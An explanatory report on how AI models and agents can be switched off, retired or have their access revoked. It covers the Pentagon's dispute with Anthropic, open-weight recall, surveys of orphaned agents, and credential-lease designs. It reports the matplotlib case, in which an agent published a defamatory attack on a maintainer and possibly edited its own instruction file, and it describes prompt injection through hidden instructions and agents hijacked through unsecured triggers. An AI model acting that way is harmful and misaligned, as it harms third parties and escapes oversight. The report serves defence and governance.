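Anthropic challenged the decision in court, and the government argued that the company might tamper with its AI tools during a war. AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes the reply that Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, filed in court in March. He wrote that Anthropic lacked "the access required to disable the technology or alter the model's behavior" before or during operations. He added that the company had never been able to shut off the military's access to Claude.

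Anthropic repeated the point in a 96-page filing to the federal appeals court in Washington on April 22. AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports that the claim concerned Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that, in the same filing, the company said it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model and could not see how the Pentagon used it, and that the Pentagon could test a model before deploying it.

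Anthropic had an interest in appearing harmless to the court, and the government had an interest in justifying the ban. But Anthropic's description is technically plausible. A developer can't send a stop command to a model on a network if it has no usable connection to that network. The Department also ran the network, so it was well placed to point to any remote access that Anthropic had left out.

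The appeals court ruled two to one for the Department on September 25. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority's reasoning concerned how Anthropic builds Claude. Anthropic had acknowledged that it trains or designs restrictions into the model so that it will not perform certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Department considered necessary and permitted by contract. That fear is about what a model contains when it is delivered, so it is compatible with Ramasamy's statement that Anthropic could not reach a copy already in use.

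A federal judge in California had ruled for Anthropic over the summer in a parallel case, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with that conclusion, because the law on supply chain risk does not require the supplier to have a bad motive. ETV Bharat reports that the ruling covers the Department and its contractors, so the rest of the federal government can still use Anthropic's products. As reported, neither court's conclusion gives Anthropic or the Department a way to switch off a model remotely.

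If Anthropic's account is right, the Department's copy of a model would keep working even if Anthropic retired that model everywhere else. Anthropic could refuse to supply updates or a newer version, and a contract might oblige the Department to delete the old one, but the Department's staff would have to delete it. Anthropic could not check from outside that they had done so, and it would not notice if the old model began making mistakes.

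The customer could switch off its copy of Claude but had trouble doing without it. Someone with the authority and the passwords can stop a single copy in moments, but the organisation may need months to prepare. Before the ban, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported an estimate that removing Claude would take at least three months. Staff would have to change how they fed data to their models and shared it with intelligence agencies, then check that a replacement worked as they expected.

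A supplier can switch off a model it hosts, even for government customers. AWS ended access to Claude 3 Haiku in its regions for US government customers on September 10, 2026, the same day as in most of its other regions. Amazon's end date applied to those customers because they were renting a hosted service.

A developer could keep some control over a copy on a customer's network by preparing it in advance. It might encrypt the weights and supply a new key every few months, or build the surrounding program so that it stops after a certain date. Supplying new keys requires a connection or a person to carry them in. An expiry date requires neither, but it fails if the customer can alter the program or set the computer's clock back. A military customer would have good reason to reject both methods, because the supplier could let the model stop working in the middle of an operation. A customer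 with less at stake might accept an expiry date so that no forgotten copy runs for years.

### Weights that anyone can download

Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website where software developers can try out its models, after US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented defamatory news stories about her. Gemma is a family of models whose weights Google has released for download, with versions small enough for phones and laptops. VentureBeat reports that Google announced the removal on October 31, 2025. Google said that people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a use it had never intended.

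Google removed Gemma from AI Studio but kept it available through its API. Other companies also kept running copies. In autumn 2026, about a year after the removal, AWS still listed three versions of Gemma 3 on Bedrock and planned to serve them until March 30, 2027. Nothing Google did to AI Studio could have affected a copy on a private laptop.

Blackburn had said that AI companies should shut models down until they can control them. A company can do that with a hosted model, but it can shut down only its own copies of a model like Gemma.

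A developer cannot switch off a model whose weights it has openly released, because each download is a complete working copy. The copy runs without connecting to the developer's servers, so the developer has no API key to cancel and no requests to refuse. The developer also doesn't know how many copies exist, because people share the file, back it up, compress it to fit smaller machines, and publish fine-tuned versions under other names.

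To recall the model, the developer would have to find every copy, persuade or compel each holder to delete it, and confirm that no backup remained. The holders may live in many countries, and some will have downloaded the file anonymously. One surviving copy is enough to start the distribution again. The developer may be able to end the licence (the legal permission to use the weights). That could matter to a company with lawyers and customers, but the file would still work.

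Developers can still take down the official download page, ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove copies, warn users about a flaw and publish a corrected version. Many people get their models from a few well-known sites, so these steps can reduce new downloads and may persuade careful users to switch. Deleting the developer's whole account is a worse idea because a stranger may then be able to take over its name.

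The same limit applies when a cloud company stops hosting an open model. In July 2026, AWS ended access to Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta had released. A customer who wanted to keep using it could obtain the weights and run them on suitable computers rented elsewhere. A customer of Claude 3 Haiku can't do this because Anthropic has not released its weights. Open weights therefore help protect users from losing a model, but they also make it harder to stop every copy.

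### What the laboratory keeps after retirement

A laboratory can retire a hosted model without deleting it. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of its publicly released models and, from then on, of models in significant internal use. OpenAI and Google make no comparable promise in their deprecation policies, though they may well keep their old weights anyway.

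A retired model still poses some risk if its weights are preserved, because it can run again. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's help, so the company has to keep protecting them even if the model no longer earns money.

When Anthropic deprecates a model, it also interviews the model about its development and deployment, and keeps the transcripts with its own analysis. It first did this with Claude Sonnet 3.6, which asked the company to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a trial page of advice for those users. It makes no general commitment to do what a model asks.

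Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole retirement process, and it is still running. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its Claude app, and to developers on request through the API. The company chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of it. It has not promised to do the same for other models, mainly because of the cost, which it says rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

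In its retirement interview, Opus 3 said it wanted to keep sharing its reflections. Anthropic suggested a blog and planned to publish a weekly essay by the model for at least three months. Employees review each essay and post it by hand without editing it, and Anthropic says it would need a strong reason to veto one. The Decoder criticised the project for encouraging vulnerable people to see chatbots as conscious.

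The blog doesn't let Opus 3 control whether it keeps running. The model writes the text, and an employee decides whether to publish it and posts it from the newsletter account. If Anthropic stopped serving the model or its staff stopped posting, the essays would end. By contrast, an agent with its own newsletter password and a weekly scheduled writing task might keep publishing after everyone at the company had forgotten about it.

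Anthropic has promised to preserve model weights for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", which leaves open what would happen to the files in a bankruptcy. A liquidator might sell them to pay creditors, and the buyer might not have to keep them, secure them or follow Anthropic's policies on their use. Nobody may want to pay to store models that have little commercial value. The effect of an acquisition is even less clear, since Anthropic might continue as a subsidiary or be merged into the buyer. In its commitments, Anthropic has not named an outside custodian for the weights or said whether it would prefer to have them deleted, sold or released to the public if it closed.

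## How many AI agents run without an owner, and what goes wrong?

Agents without an owner are hard to count. An agent inside a company loses its owner when an employee changes jobs or a team loses interest in a project, and usually nobody announces it, whereas laboratories announce a date when they retire a model. The main surveys count agents that have not run for a while, or agents that the security team did not know about, but agents in either group may still have an owner.

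### Why closing an employee's account leaves the agent working

Suppose an employee in a purchasing department builds an agent that reads suppliers' invoices, checks them against orders and enters them in the accounts. It runs on the servers of an automation service the company rents, so it doesn't need her laptop. She sets it to start at two every morning.

The agent needs access to three systems. For the mailbox, she approves an access token tied to her own account. For the accounting software, she creates a service account and pastes its API key into the agent's settings. For the order database, a colleague sends her a key in a chat message. Such habits are common. In 1Password's survey, 24% of developers wrote credentials directly into code or settings, and 20% shared them with colleagues by chat or email (Atwell, 2026, *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*).

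When she resigns, HR tells IT, which disables her entry in the company directory, the central list of people who may log in. She can no longer log in to any service that checks the directory. The scheduler doesn't check it, so the agent starts as usual at two the next morning. The agent sends its API key to the accounting software, which checks that the key is valid and what it permits, but not whether the person who created it still works there. The key for the order database works for the same reason.

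The mailbox token is the most likely of the three to fail, because it was issued for her own account. Some services cancel such tokens when an account closes, while others accept them until they expire or someone cancels them separately. If the token fails, the agent can't read new invoices but can still write to the accounts. Any error message will probably go to her old mailbox, which nobody reads.

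The IT department could cancel the keys if it knew about them. But a third of the IT and security staff in 1Password's survey had no idea how many agents or other non-human accounts their company used. About 35% of all respondents said their company managed agents through its existing processes for controlling access, and 21% said it had no formal approach yet. A process that starts from a list of departing people will miss a service account that isn't in anyone's name. Activity records may not help either, because 68% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's.

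When an agent's owner resigns, that at least starts a procedure. The agent also loses its owner if that person moves to another department and keeps their login, if the company cancels the project the agent served, or if the owner forgets about the agent. HR has no reason to tell IT in any of these cases.

### What the surveys counted

Three security companies have paid for research on the agents that organisations run, and all three sell products for managing the problems they measured. Arrakis Security examined its customers' systems, and 1Password surveyed technical staff. Token Security paid for *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance.

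| Research | What it examined | When | Part played by the company that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis, as reported by Help Net Security | Thousands of agents in customers' working systems | A 12-week period, for a 2026 report | Arrakis did the analysis itself |
| Cloud Security Alliance (2026) | Online answers from 418 IT and security professionals in various countries | January 2026 | Token Security helped write the questions; the alliance analysed the answers |
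| 1Password, as reported by Atwell | Online answers from 1,000 full-time staff at US firms with at least 250 employees, half of them in IT or security and half developers or engineers | May 26 to June 3, 2026 | A research firm prepared the survey for 1Password |

Arrakis found that about 76% of enabled agents had not run in the previous 60 days, and 44% had not run in the previous 180. The study lasted only 12 weeks, so the 180-day figure must rely on run records from before it began. The 180-day figure is the better sign of abandonment, because an agent that prepares a quarterly report can look dormant at 60 days but not at 180. However, an agent that runs once a year can look dormant at both.

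Many of the agents were also easy to misuse. Arrakis found that 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger, a way to start the agent without proper checks, and that 19% had settings containing API keys and tokens that never expire.

Help Net Security reports that 82% of agents in the study had at least one "exposure", but this figure is less informative than it looks. In the study, 70% of agents connected to a service that Arrakis classed as sensitive, such as cloud storage, and 99.4% of those had no verified control against data leaks on that connection. About 70% of all agents therefore lacked a verified control on a sensitive connection. If that counts as an exposure, as the study's categories suggest, it accounts for most of the 82% by itself. Some of these agents may also have had a control that Arrakis could not confirm.

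Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, explained the dormant agents by saying that "in most companies nobody owns it" when an agent falls out of use. That is plausible, but the reported figures cover when agents last ran and how their owners or former owners configured them, not how many agents have an owner.

The Cloud Security Alliance's main figure is also 82%, but it is the share of respondents who said their organisation had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year; 41% said this had happened more than once. The alliance headlined its press release with the claim that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but respondents were reporting agents their organisations had already found. Their answers don't show how many agents remain undiscovered, or what share of a company's agents they make up.

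An agent unknown to the security team may have an attentive owner elsewhere in the company. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 40% of respondents said such agents had been found in workflows created by software developers. An agent that a developer built last week without telling anyone is a security problem, but it isn't orphaned.

In the same survey, only 21% of respondents reported a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. But 59% said they clearly documented each agent's purpose, and 68% said they reviewed permissions. Companies seem to take more care when deploying agents than when retiring them. The alliance uses the term "retirement debt" for the permissions left over when agents aren't fully retired.

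In 1Password's survey, 40% of developers gave agents access that continued after the task ended. Among all respondents, 34% said their company had failed to replace credentials for non-human accounts or had left them active for longer than intended. Those accounts include ordinary scripts as well as agents, so the 34% figure would overstate the problem for agents alone. Half of the respondents who called their company's approach "highly secure" still said they could not fully see which agents used its credentials.

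The results of such surveys also depend on who answers and how the question is worded. In the survey that Token Security financed, 65% of respondents reported an incident related to an AI agent in the past year. In separate Cloud Security Alliance research, 47% reported a security incident involving an agent. The second survey's narrower wording may explain some of the gap, but neither number is precise enough to support a claim about companies in general.

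None of the three samples is random. Arrakis's customers may have bought its product because they had lost track of their agents, or because they take more care than most companies, so its figures could be too high or too low. Because the figures pool agents across customers, one firm with hundreds of abandoned experiments can also raise the average. The other two surveys asked individuals about their employers, so two respondents may work for the same firm, and someone in IT may know little about what the sales department has built.

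The surveys make it likely that orphaned agents are common in companies that use many agents, because so many agents sit idle and so few companies have a procedure for retiring them. But the surveys don't support a percentage, because even an exact count of dormant agents wouldn't show how many agents are orphaned. A company with 100 agents, 76 of them dormant, has no orphaned agents if somebody looks after every one, perhaps keeping the dormant ones for an annual audit. It has 100 if everyone who built them has left and nobody took over.

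### How unattended agents fail

An agent's information goes out of date because its model's training ends on a certain date and its instructions describe the company as it was when somebody wrote them. Suppose the invoice agent's instructions give a sales tax rate of 8%, and the rate rises to 9%. The agent goes on entering 8%, and no error message appears because the software is still working as designed. If it handles 50 invoices each working day and the change affects a tenth of them, it makes five wrong entries a day. An owner who checks its work every Friday would find 25 mistakes, but if nobody looks until an audit after 250 working days, the auditor would find 1,250.

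The agent's surroundings can change in other ways. A supplier may redesign its invoices, a colleague may rename a column in the order database, or the company hosting the model may replace it with a newer one. Each change is harmless if somebody tests the agent afterwards.

Companies can miss wrong output even from agents they are actively using. An IT executive told 1Password's researchers that an agent had taken data from the wrong system because its permissions were too broad. The company then produced inaccurate reports and took a while to trace the cause. Among the surveyed developers who use agents, 28% had seen inaccurate outputs. These answers suggest that a company can't count on noticing an agent's mistakes by chance after its owner has left, though they don't show whether agents become less accurate with age.

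An expired credential is easier to notice because the agent stops working. In the same survey, 38% of respondents said credential problems with non-human accounts had caused outages, disruptions or delays. If an orphaned agent fails this way, someone may ask what it does for the first time in months.

Security flaws accumulate too. Researchers keep finding them in the software around models, and somebody has to install each fix. *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026), by the security company Reco, counts 525 vulnerabilities in tools for agents and language models over eighteen months, or about 29 a month. Any one agent uses only a few of these tools, but without an owner it may keep every flaw found in them. The scan by Gu and colleagues found that about one in seven public AI apps ran components with known flaws. This suggests that missing updates are common, although the scan covered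 maintained apps as well as abandoned ones.

An unattended agent that never updates keeps its old flaws, but installing every update immediately can let in an attacker's code before anyone has had time to warn about it. Biometric Update's *AI agents are already inside your digital infrastructure* quotes a company release about an attack on March 31, 2026, in which North Korean state hackers took over the account of the main maintainer of the programming library Axios. The first infection came 89 seconds after they published their altered version. In another case, an autonomous coding assistant updated the tool LiteLLM to a version containing malicious code, with no human involved, and the security firm SentinelOne blocked it.

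Outsiders can also use an agent's access without finding a flaw in its code. Many agents start when another program sends a message to a web address, called a webhook. A secure webhook accepts only messages that carry a signature computed from a shared secret, so knowing the address isn't enough. About a quarter of the dormant agents in Arrakis's study, or roughly 19 of every 100 enabled agents, had a webhook that accepted messages from outside the organisation without a signature. Some triggers also accepted the same message twice, so someone who intercepted a genuine message could send it again.

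Starting an agent doesn't give an outsider full control of it. A stranger who triggers the invoice agent might only make it check the mailbox early, but if the agent reads the text of the message, the stranger can put instructions there. In 1Password's survey, 47% of developers said an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions hidden in a web page, document, email or tool's output. Jason Meller, a 1Password executive, said that models in the company's tests were nearly perfect at recognising phishing, but agents did not stop partway through a task when they recognised it.

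Help Net Security reports that some agents in Arrakis's study could pass a task to a second agent that had its own credentials, and receive the result. An intruder who controls the first agent could then obtain data that the first agent has no permission to read.

Silverfort, an identity security company, found another way to take over accounts in Microsoft's Entra ID, which manages accounts for people and programs. Biometric Update reports that a person whose only role was to administer agents could become the owner of an unrelated program's account, add a new credential and log in as that program. An attentive owner might notice the extra credential at the next review, but a program without an owner may never be reviewed.

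Most of this evidence shows what outsiders could do with neglected access but gives little indication of how often they do it. 1Password cites a Verizon study in which credential abuse appeared in 39% of data breaches, but that figure covers all kinds of breaches, with no separate count for those involving orphaned agents.

People affected by an agent's mistakes also need someone to tell. When 1Password asked who is held accountable for agents in practice, 24% of respondents named the leaders of a team or department, 19% the person using the agent, 17% the company's leadership and 13% the security team. Meller told Help Net Security that whoever authorised the agent's access should be accountable. That is clear while the person is still at the company, but if the employee who authorised the invoice agent has left, a supplier would have to complain to someone who can no longer correct the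 accounts.

### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, after he rejected code it had submitted. Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts, is downloaded about 130 million times a month, according to his first post about the incident, quoted in jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Its volunteers had been struggling with a surge of poor contributions made with coding agents, so they required every submission to involve a human who could show that they understood the changes.

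The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, a program that gives a model tools, scheduled tasks and files that serve as its memory. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* quotes at length from a statement later published by the agent's operator, who remains anonymous. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in open-source projects and submit the fixes. It had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one.

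The operator had set up the agent to need little attention. It scheduled its own reminders to look for work and answer comments on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also kept a blog, so the operator could read about its work instead of receiving messages. When it told the operator about a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

On February 10, the agent used its GitHub account, crabby-rathbun (2026), to propose replacing one function in matplotlib with another to make it slightly faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal. He explains that he had set the task aside to help new human contributors learn how the project works, and that writing it up took him longer than making the change himself would have. The volunteers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted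 the code from a person either.

The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog, accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. The post contained factual errors of the kind that language models invent. The agent linked to it from the closed proposal and commented, "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

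Shambaugh later reconstructed the agent's activity from its public GitHub records and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in and kept working for at least another 51 hours. During that time it published an apology, but the original post stayed online. It also kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about that work.

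Shambaugh did not know whom to complain to, so he publicly asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if necessary, and urged everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. Anyone who claimed the agent had to post a unique key from one of its accounts to prove that they held its credentials. For several days no one came forward.

The same week, the news site Ars Technica also misrepresented Shambaugh, in an article about the incident that included quotations from him that an AI tool had made up. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted what had happened, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh pointed out that readers knew whom to blame and that the publication had a reputation to protect. Neither was true of the agent's blog. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post.

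#### Did the agent act on its own?

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed to have told the agent afterwards only that it "should act more professional". Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent.

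The 59 hours of continuous work make the last possibility unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against the second. The operator could have sent an instruction at any point during those hours, which Shambaugh lists among the reasons for doubt. The operator is also anonymous, published no full record of the agent's activity and had an obvious interest in appearing uninvolved. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that it would be easy to tell one to do it. A reader quoted in *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its instructions.

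Some of those instructions are now public. OpenClaw agents read, and can edit, a file called SOUL.md that describes their personality in plain English. The operator's version called the agent a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to "stand down" when it was right and to champion free speech. It did not instruct the agent to attack anyone. The operator did not know when two of these lines had entered the file.

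Shambaugh therefore considered two versions of the 75% case. The operator may have written a combative instruction file and paid little attention to the results, or the agent may have edited the file to be more combative without the operator keeping track of the changes. Shambaugh thought the truth was probably somewhere between the two.

The level of supervision is less uncertain. Even by the operator's account, the operator let the agent publish under its own name without review and responded to a report of angry reactions with one short message. If the operator ordered the attack, the agent had more supervision than the statement admits, but the victim still had no way to find the operator.

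#### How long it ran, and who could have stopped it

The agent probably ran for about ten days. Larson (2026), in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, judged from the agent's website that it had published the attack within four days of starting work. Shambaugh reports that the operator then kept it running for another six days without explaining why. The agent was no longer active on GitHub when Shambaugh published the operator's account, in a post that Schneier had linked to by February 20.

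The operator could have stopped the agent at any time by shutting down the virtual machine or cancelling the scheduled tasks. A comment from the agent's account wrongly suggested that an operator could do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. Shambaugh thinks the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it. The operator apologized conditionally in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

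GitHub hosted both the agent's account and its blog, so it could have suspended the account and removed the post. That would have dealt with most of the harm to Shambaugh, but the program would have kept running on the operator's machine and could have tried to work through another site.

The companies that supplied the agent's models were less able to stop it. The operator switched among several of them so that none would see everything the agent did, and if one had refused its requests, the agent could have continued with another company's model. *About MJ Rathbun*, the agent's profile, also mentions an interest in earning cryptocurrency to pay for access to models. If the agent had succeeded, cutting off the operator's payments might not have stopped it either.

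Matplotlib's volunteers could reject the agent's code, but they had no control over its blog or its work on other projects. Shambaugh had the most reason to want the agent stopped, but could only ask for that to happen.

The agent was never strictly orphaned, because its operator was reading its messages and had everything needed to shut it down. But nobody outside knew the operator's name, so to Shambaugh the agent looked exactly like one whose owner had vanished. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a commentary by a bioethicist, argues that every agent acting in public should have a publicly named person who authorised it and can switch it off.

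Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down. He also asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so the public could still see what it had done.

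## How can an agent's access be made to end when its owner leaves?

The invoice agent in the purchasing department kept working after its owner resigned because the accounting software never checked whether she was still employed. A company can prevent this by giving the agent short-lived credentials and renewing them only while the agent has a named owner.

### Three designs

A permanent API key works until someone remembers to cancel it. Surapani and colleagues describe such cancellation as manual and irregular.

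A short-lived token expires after, say, 15 minutes, and the agent's program then requests a new one. South describes existing software that issues short-lived identities to programs and replaces them automatically. A thief who copies the token can use it for 15 minutes at most. But short-lived tokens alone don't end an agent's access when its owner leaves. If the issuer renews the token for any program that can prove it is the invoice agent, the agent will keep getting new tokens for years.

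Under a lease, the issuer looks the agent up in a register before renewing its access with a new token, and refuses if no current owner is listed. The register has to record who owns each agent, because checking only the company directory would miss an owner who has changed departments but still works at the company.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a version in which the owner issues the permission personally. In its example, Alice, the accountable owner of a trading agent, allows it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission lapses at the end of that period, and if Alice has left, she isn't there to issue another. This works even if nobody records her departure, but she has to keep issuing permissions for as long as the agent is useful.

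| Design | What ends the access | What happens if everyone forgets the agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent key | Someone cancels it | Access continues indefinitely | Depends on memory |
| Short-lived token with automatic renewal | Someone tells the issuer to stop renewing it | Access continues through repeated renewals | Limits theft, but not the loss of an owner |
| Lease tied to a named owner | The register no longer lists a current owner | Access ends soon after someone records the departure | Can stop an agent that people need |

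Researchers have paid little attention to permissions that expire. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 72 dealt with what an agent is authorised to do. It found almost no mechanisms for withdrawing a permission while the agent is in use or letting it expire. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared 21 papers and open-source systems with five commercial agents. Few of the research systems let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted. Most of the commercial agents did, but that control is useful only while the owner is still there to use it.

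### How long access can last after the owner leaves

With a lease, the longest time an agent can keep acting after its owner leaves is

*D* + *T* + *W*,

where *D* is the time until someone records the departure, *T* is the remaining life of the agent's token at that moment, and *W* is the time that outside services need to finish work they have already accepted. For a worst case, *T* is the token's full life, because the agent may have renewed it a moment before the register changed.

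Suppose the owner of the invoice agent leaves at 9:00 and HR records it at 13:00. The agent renewed its 15-minute token just before 13:00, so it can send requests until almost 13:15. Its last request is a batch of invoices that takes the accounting software 30 minutes to enter. The agent's last effect therefore comes no later than 13:45:

4 hours + 15 minutes + 30 minutes = 4 hours 45 minutes.

A permanent key has no such bound because *T*, and therefore the sum, has no upper limit, even if HR records the departure immediately. An administrator might cancel the key that afternoon, but the design doesn't require access to end by any particular date.

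Most of the exposure in this example comes from HR's delay in recording the departure. Cutting the token's life from 15 minutes to 5 would save only 10 minutes. Entering the owner's last day in advance, so that the register changed as she left, would cut the bound by four hours, to 45 minutes. The delay can easily be longer. If she leaves at five on a Friday afternoon and HR records it at nine on Monday, *D* is 64 hours.

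Sometimes no departure is ever recorded, because the owner is a contractor who was never in the HR system, or because she still works for the company but has lost interest in the agent. *D* then has no limit either, and the lease keeps renewing itself just as an ordinary short-lived token would. The company can prevent this by also requiring the owner to confirm every 30 days that the agent is still needed. In the worst case, she confirms and leaves the same day, and the agent keeps its access for another 30 days and 45 minutes. That is slow, but the limit holds even if HR never learns that she left.

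*W* can also be longer than it looks. If the accounting software accepts an instruction to pay a supplier a week later, *W* is a week. The software could avoid this by checking the agent's authority again just before sending the payment.

### Revocation, deprovisioning and sub-agents

Revocation shortens *T* but may leave the agent's identity in place. If IT revoked the invoice agent's mailbox token but kept its entry in the company's identity system, the agent might obtain a new token the next morning. South warns that such an identity can keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, and so remain a dormant threat. One of IT Brew's interviewees gives the example of a Google Cloud setting that accepts tokens from Microsoft's Entra. Somebody has to remove that setting in Google Cloud.

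Deprovisioning removes the agent's identity itself. South recommends that companies do this with SCIM, a standard protocol they already use to create and remove employees' accounts across many services. An experimental draft would give each agent its own SCIM entry, listing its attributes and owners. When the company deletes the entry, its identity system would notify outside services through the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for passing on security events. Each service would then remove the agent from its access lists, and somebody would transfer or close whatever the agent owned there. South reports no test of this process.

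Cancellation also has to reach every sub-agent, meaning any agent to which the first agent gives part of its task. The invoice agent might ask a translation agent to read a Polish invoice and give it permission to open only that file. If the invoice agent gets a token for this narrower permission from a central server, the server has a record of the token and can cancel it, but each new token requires an extra request. Some kinds of token let the agent make a narrower copy by itself. That is faster, but there may be no complete list of the copies, and South calls revocation in such arrangements "largely unsolved".

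Sub-agents can lengthen the exposure even if every token is short-lived. Suppose each agent may issue a sub-agent a fresh 15-minute token just before its own expires. A chain of three sub-agents would add 45 minutes to the bound in the example, making it 5 hours 30 minutes, and an unlimited chain would remove the bound. If no token may outlast the one it came from, the bound stays at 4 hours 45 minutes however long the chain is.

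South also suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows, because a fast agent can do a lot in 15 minutes. If the invoice agent's token allowed 50 entries, a late cancellation could lead to at most 50 wrong entries per token.

An operator needs to revoke agents' access, because agents that are only told to stop may keep working. *Airlock* (2026) lists the stop controls in widely used software for building and connecting agents. Under the Model Context Protocol, the program that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, has no command to cancel everything, so an operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one at a time, and each cancellation may fail. CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and number of steps. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message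 keep working on it.

### What happened when researchers tested cancellation

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* tests its two-stage method on an action that a program has already scheduled. The first stage is a stop at the issuer, and the second is a barrier at each outside service. Some runs used only a cancellation message, which the program acknowledged. One run used only the first stage, and others used both.

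The scheduled action went through in both runs with cancellation alone and in the single run that stopped only the issuer. The barrier stopped it in both basic runs. It also held after a restart and against a program that had loaded its information before the shutdown. These runs were among 17 cases, all of which had the results expected from the design. Everything ran locally, without any outside service, and the "actions" were harmless records. The results show that the design works as intended and that the barrier is what stopped the action, but not that commercial services would install such barriers.

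The design has three verdicts: the old authority can no longer cause anything new, it still can, or the evidence is indeterminate. If a service offers no way to check what is still pending, the verdict stays indeterminate however long the company waits. An IT department could adopt this rule without the paper's software by marking as unresolved every service it has heard nothing from.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested how far a cancellation gets across several machines. They divide its path into six stages:

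1. The issuer records that the permission has ended.
2. The issuer's system puts a notice in its outgoing queue.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiving system stores it.
5. Every gateway, meaning a program that lets an agent's requests through to a tool, starts refusing the permission.
6. No further action takes place under it.

In the main experiment, two receiving systems each passed notices to four gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the cancellation looked successful up to the fourth stage. But its gateways kept accepting requests, and 112 of 225 test requests took effect, creating files or database entries. No requests took effect when the connection was working or after the researchers repaired it.

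Liu and colleagues had assigned exactly 112 requests to the four cut-off gateways beforehand, and all of them went through in every repetition, so the figure of 112 doesn't estimate how often cancellation fails in practice. They showed that an administrator can have a valid receipt for a cancellation that half the system has not applied. No monitoring of the first four stages could reveal this, because the records look the same whether or not the gateways have received the cancellation.

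Another test used an agent that chose its own next steps, on ten tasks involving files and databases, each run twice. When cancellation worked, the agent made 31 further requests and the gateways refused them all. When the connection was blocked, 344 requests got through and 145 of them changed something. The agent probably made far more requests in the second case because it received no signal to stop.

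A revocation notice can't reach a gateway that is cut off from the network, but an expiry date can still work there because the gateway needs only a clock to check whether a token has expired. Revocation is faster when the connections work, so the two methods complement each other. The revocation paper adds that expiry counts as proof only if the clock is reliable and the limit also covers permissions derived from the original one.

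### An orderly shutdown

Revoking all of an agent's access at once is right if an attacker controls it, but if the agent has only lost its owner, the company usually has time to revoke access step by step.

In a literature review, Surapani and colleagues propose that each agent be in one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. A registered agent would have an identity and an owner on file, and an active one could also use its access. A suspended agent would lose its access temporarily, and a retired one permanently. The company keeps the records in every state, so ending an agent's access doesn't erase the evidence of what it did. The reviewers did not test the proposal. It suits a lease well, because the agent can be suspended automatically when the lease ends, and a person can then decide whether to retire it.

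The first step is to find out who depends on the agent. One of IT Brew's interviewees recommends reviewing its last 60 days of activity, including how people start it and which other agents it interacts with. For the invoice agent, that would probably reveal the monthly payment run, which uses its entries, but it could miss a report that the finance team prepares each quarter, so somebody should also ask the team. The agent software won't produce a list of dependants. According to *Airlock*, none of the frameworks it examined can trace who has used an agent's faulty output. Keeping a list from the day the agent goes live is easier, because its owner is still there to write it.

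Next, the company suspends the agent but keeps its instructions and settings so that the agent can be restarted quickly. If nobody misses the agent over a full monthly cycle, that is some evidence that the company can remove it permanently.

Then IT cancels the agent's credentials one by one at the services that accept them. Any other program that shares a credential with the agent needs its own first. IT Brew's interviewees suggest two ways to make this easier in future. One is to give each agent its own key for each service. The other is to keep the keys in a separate program that grants access on request, so that the agent never holds a key and IT can cut it off in one place.

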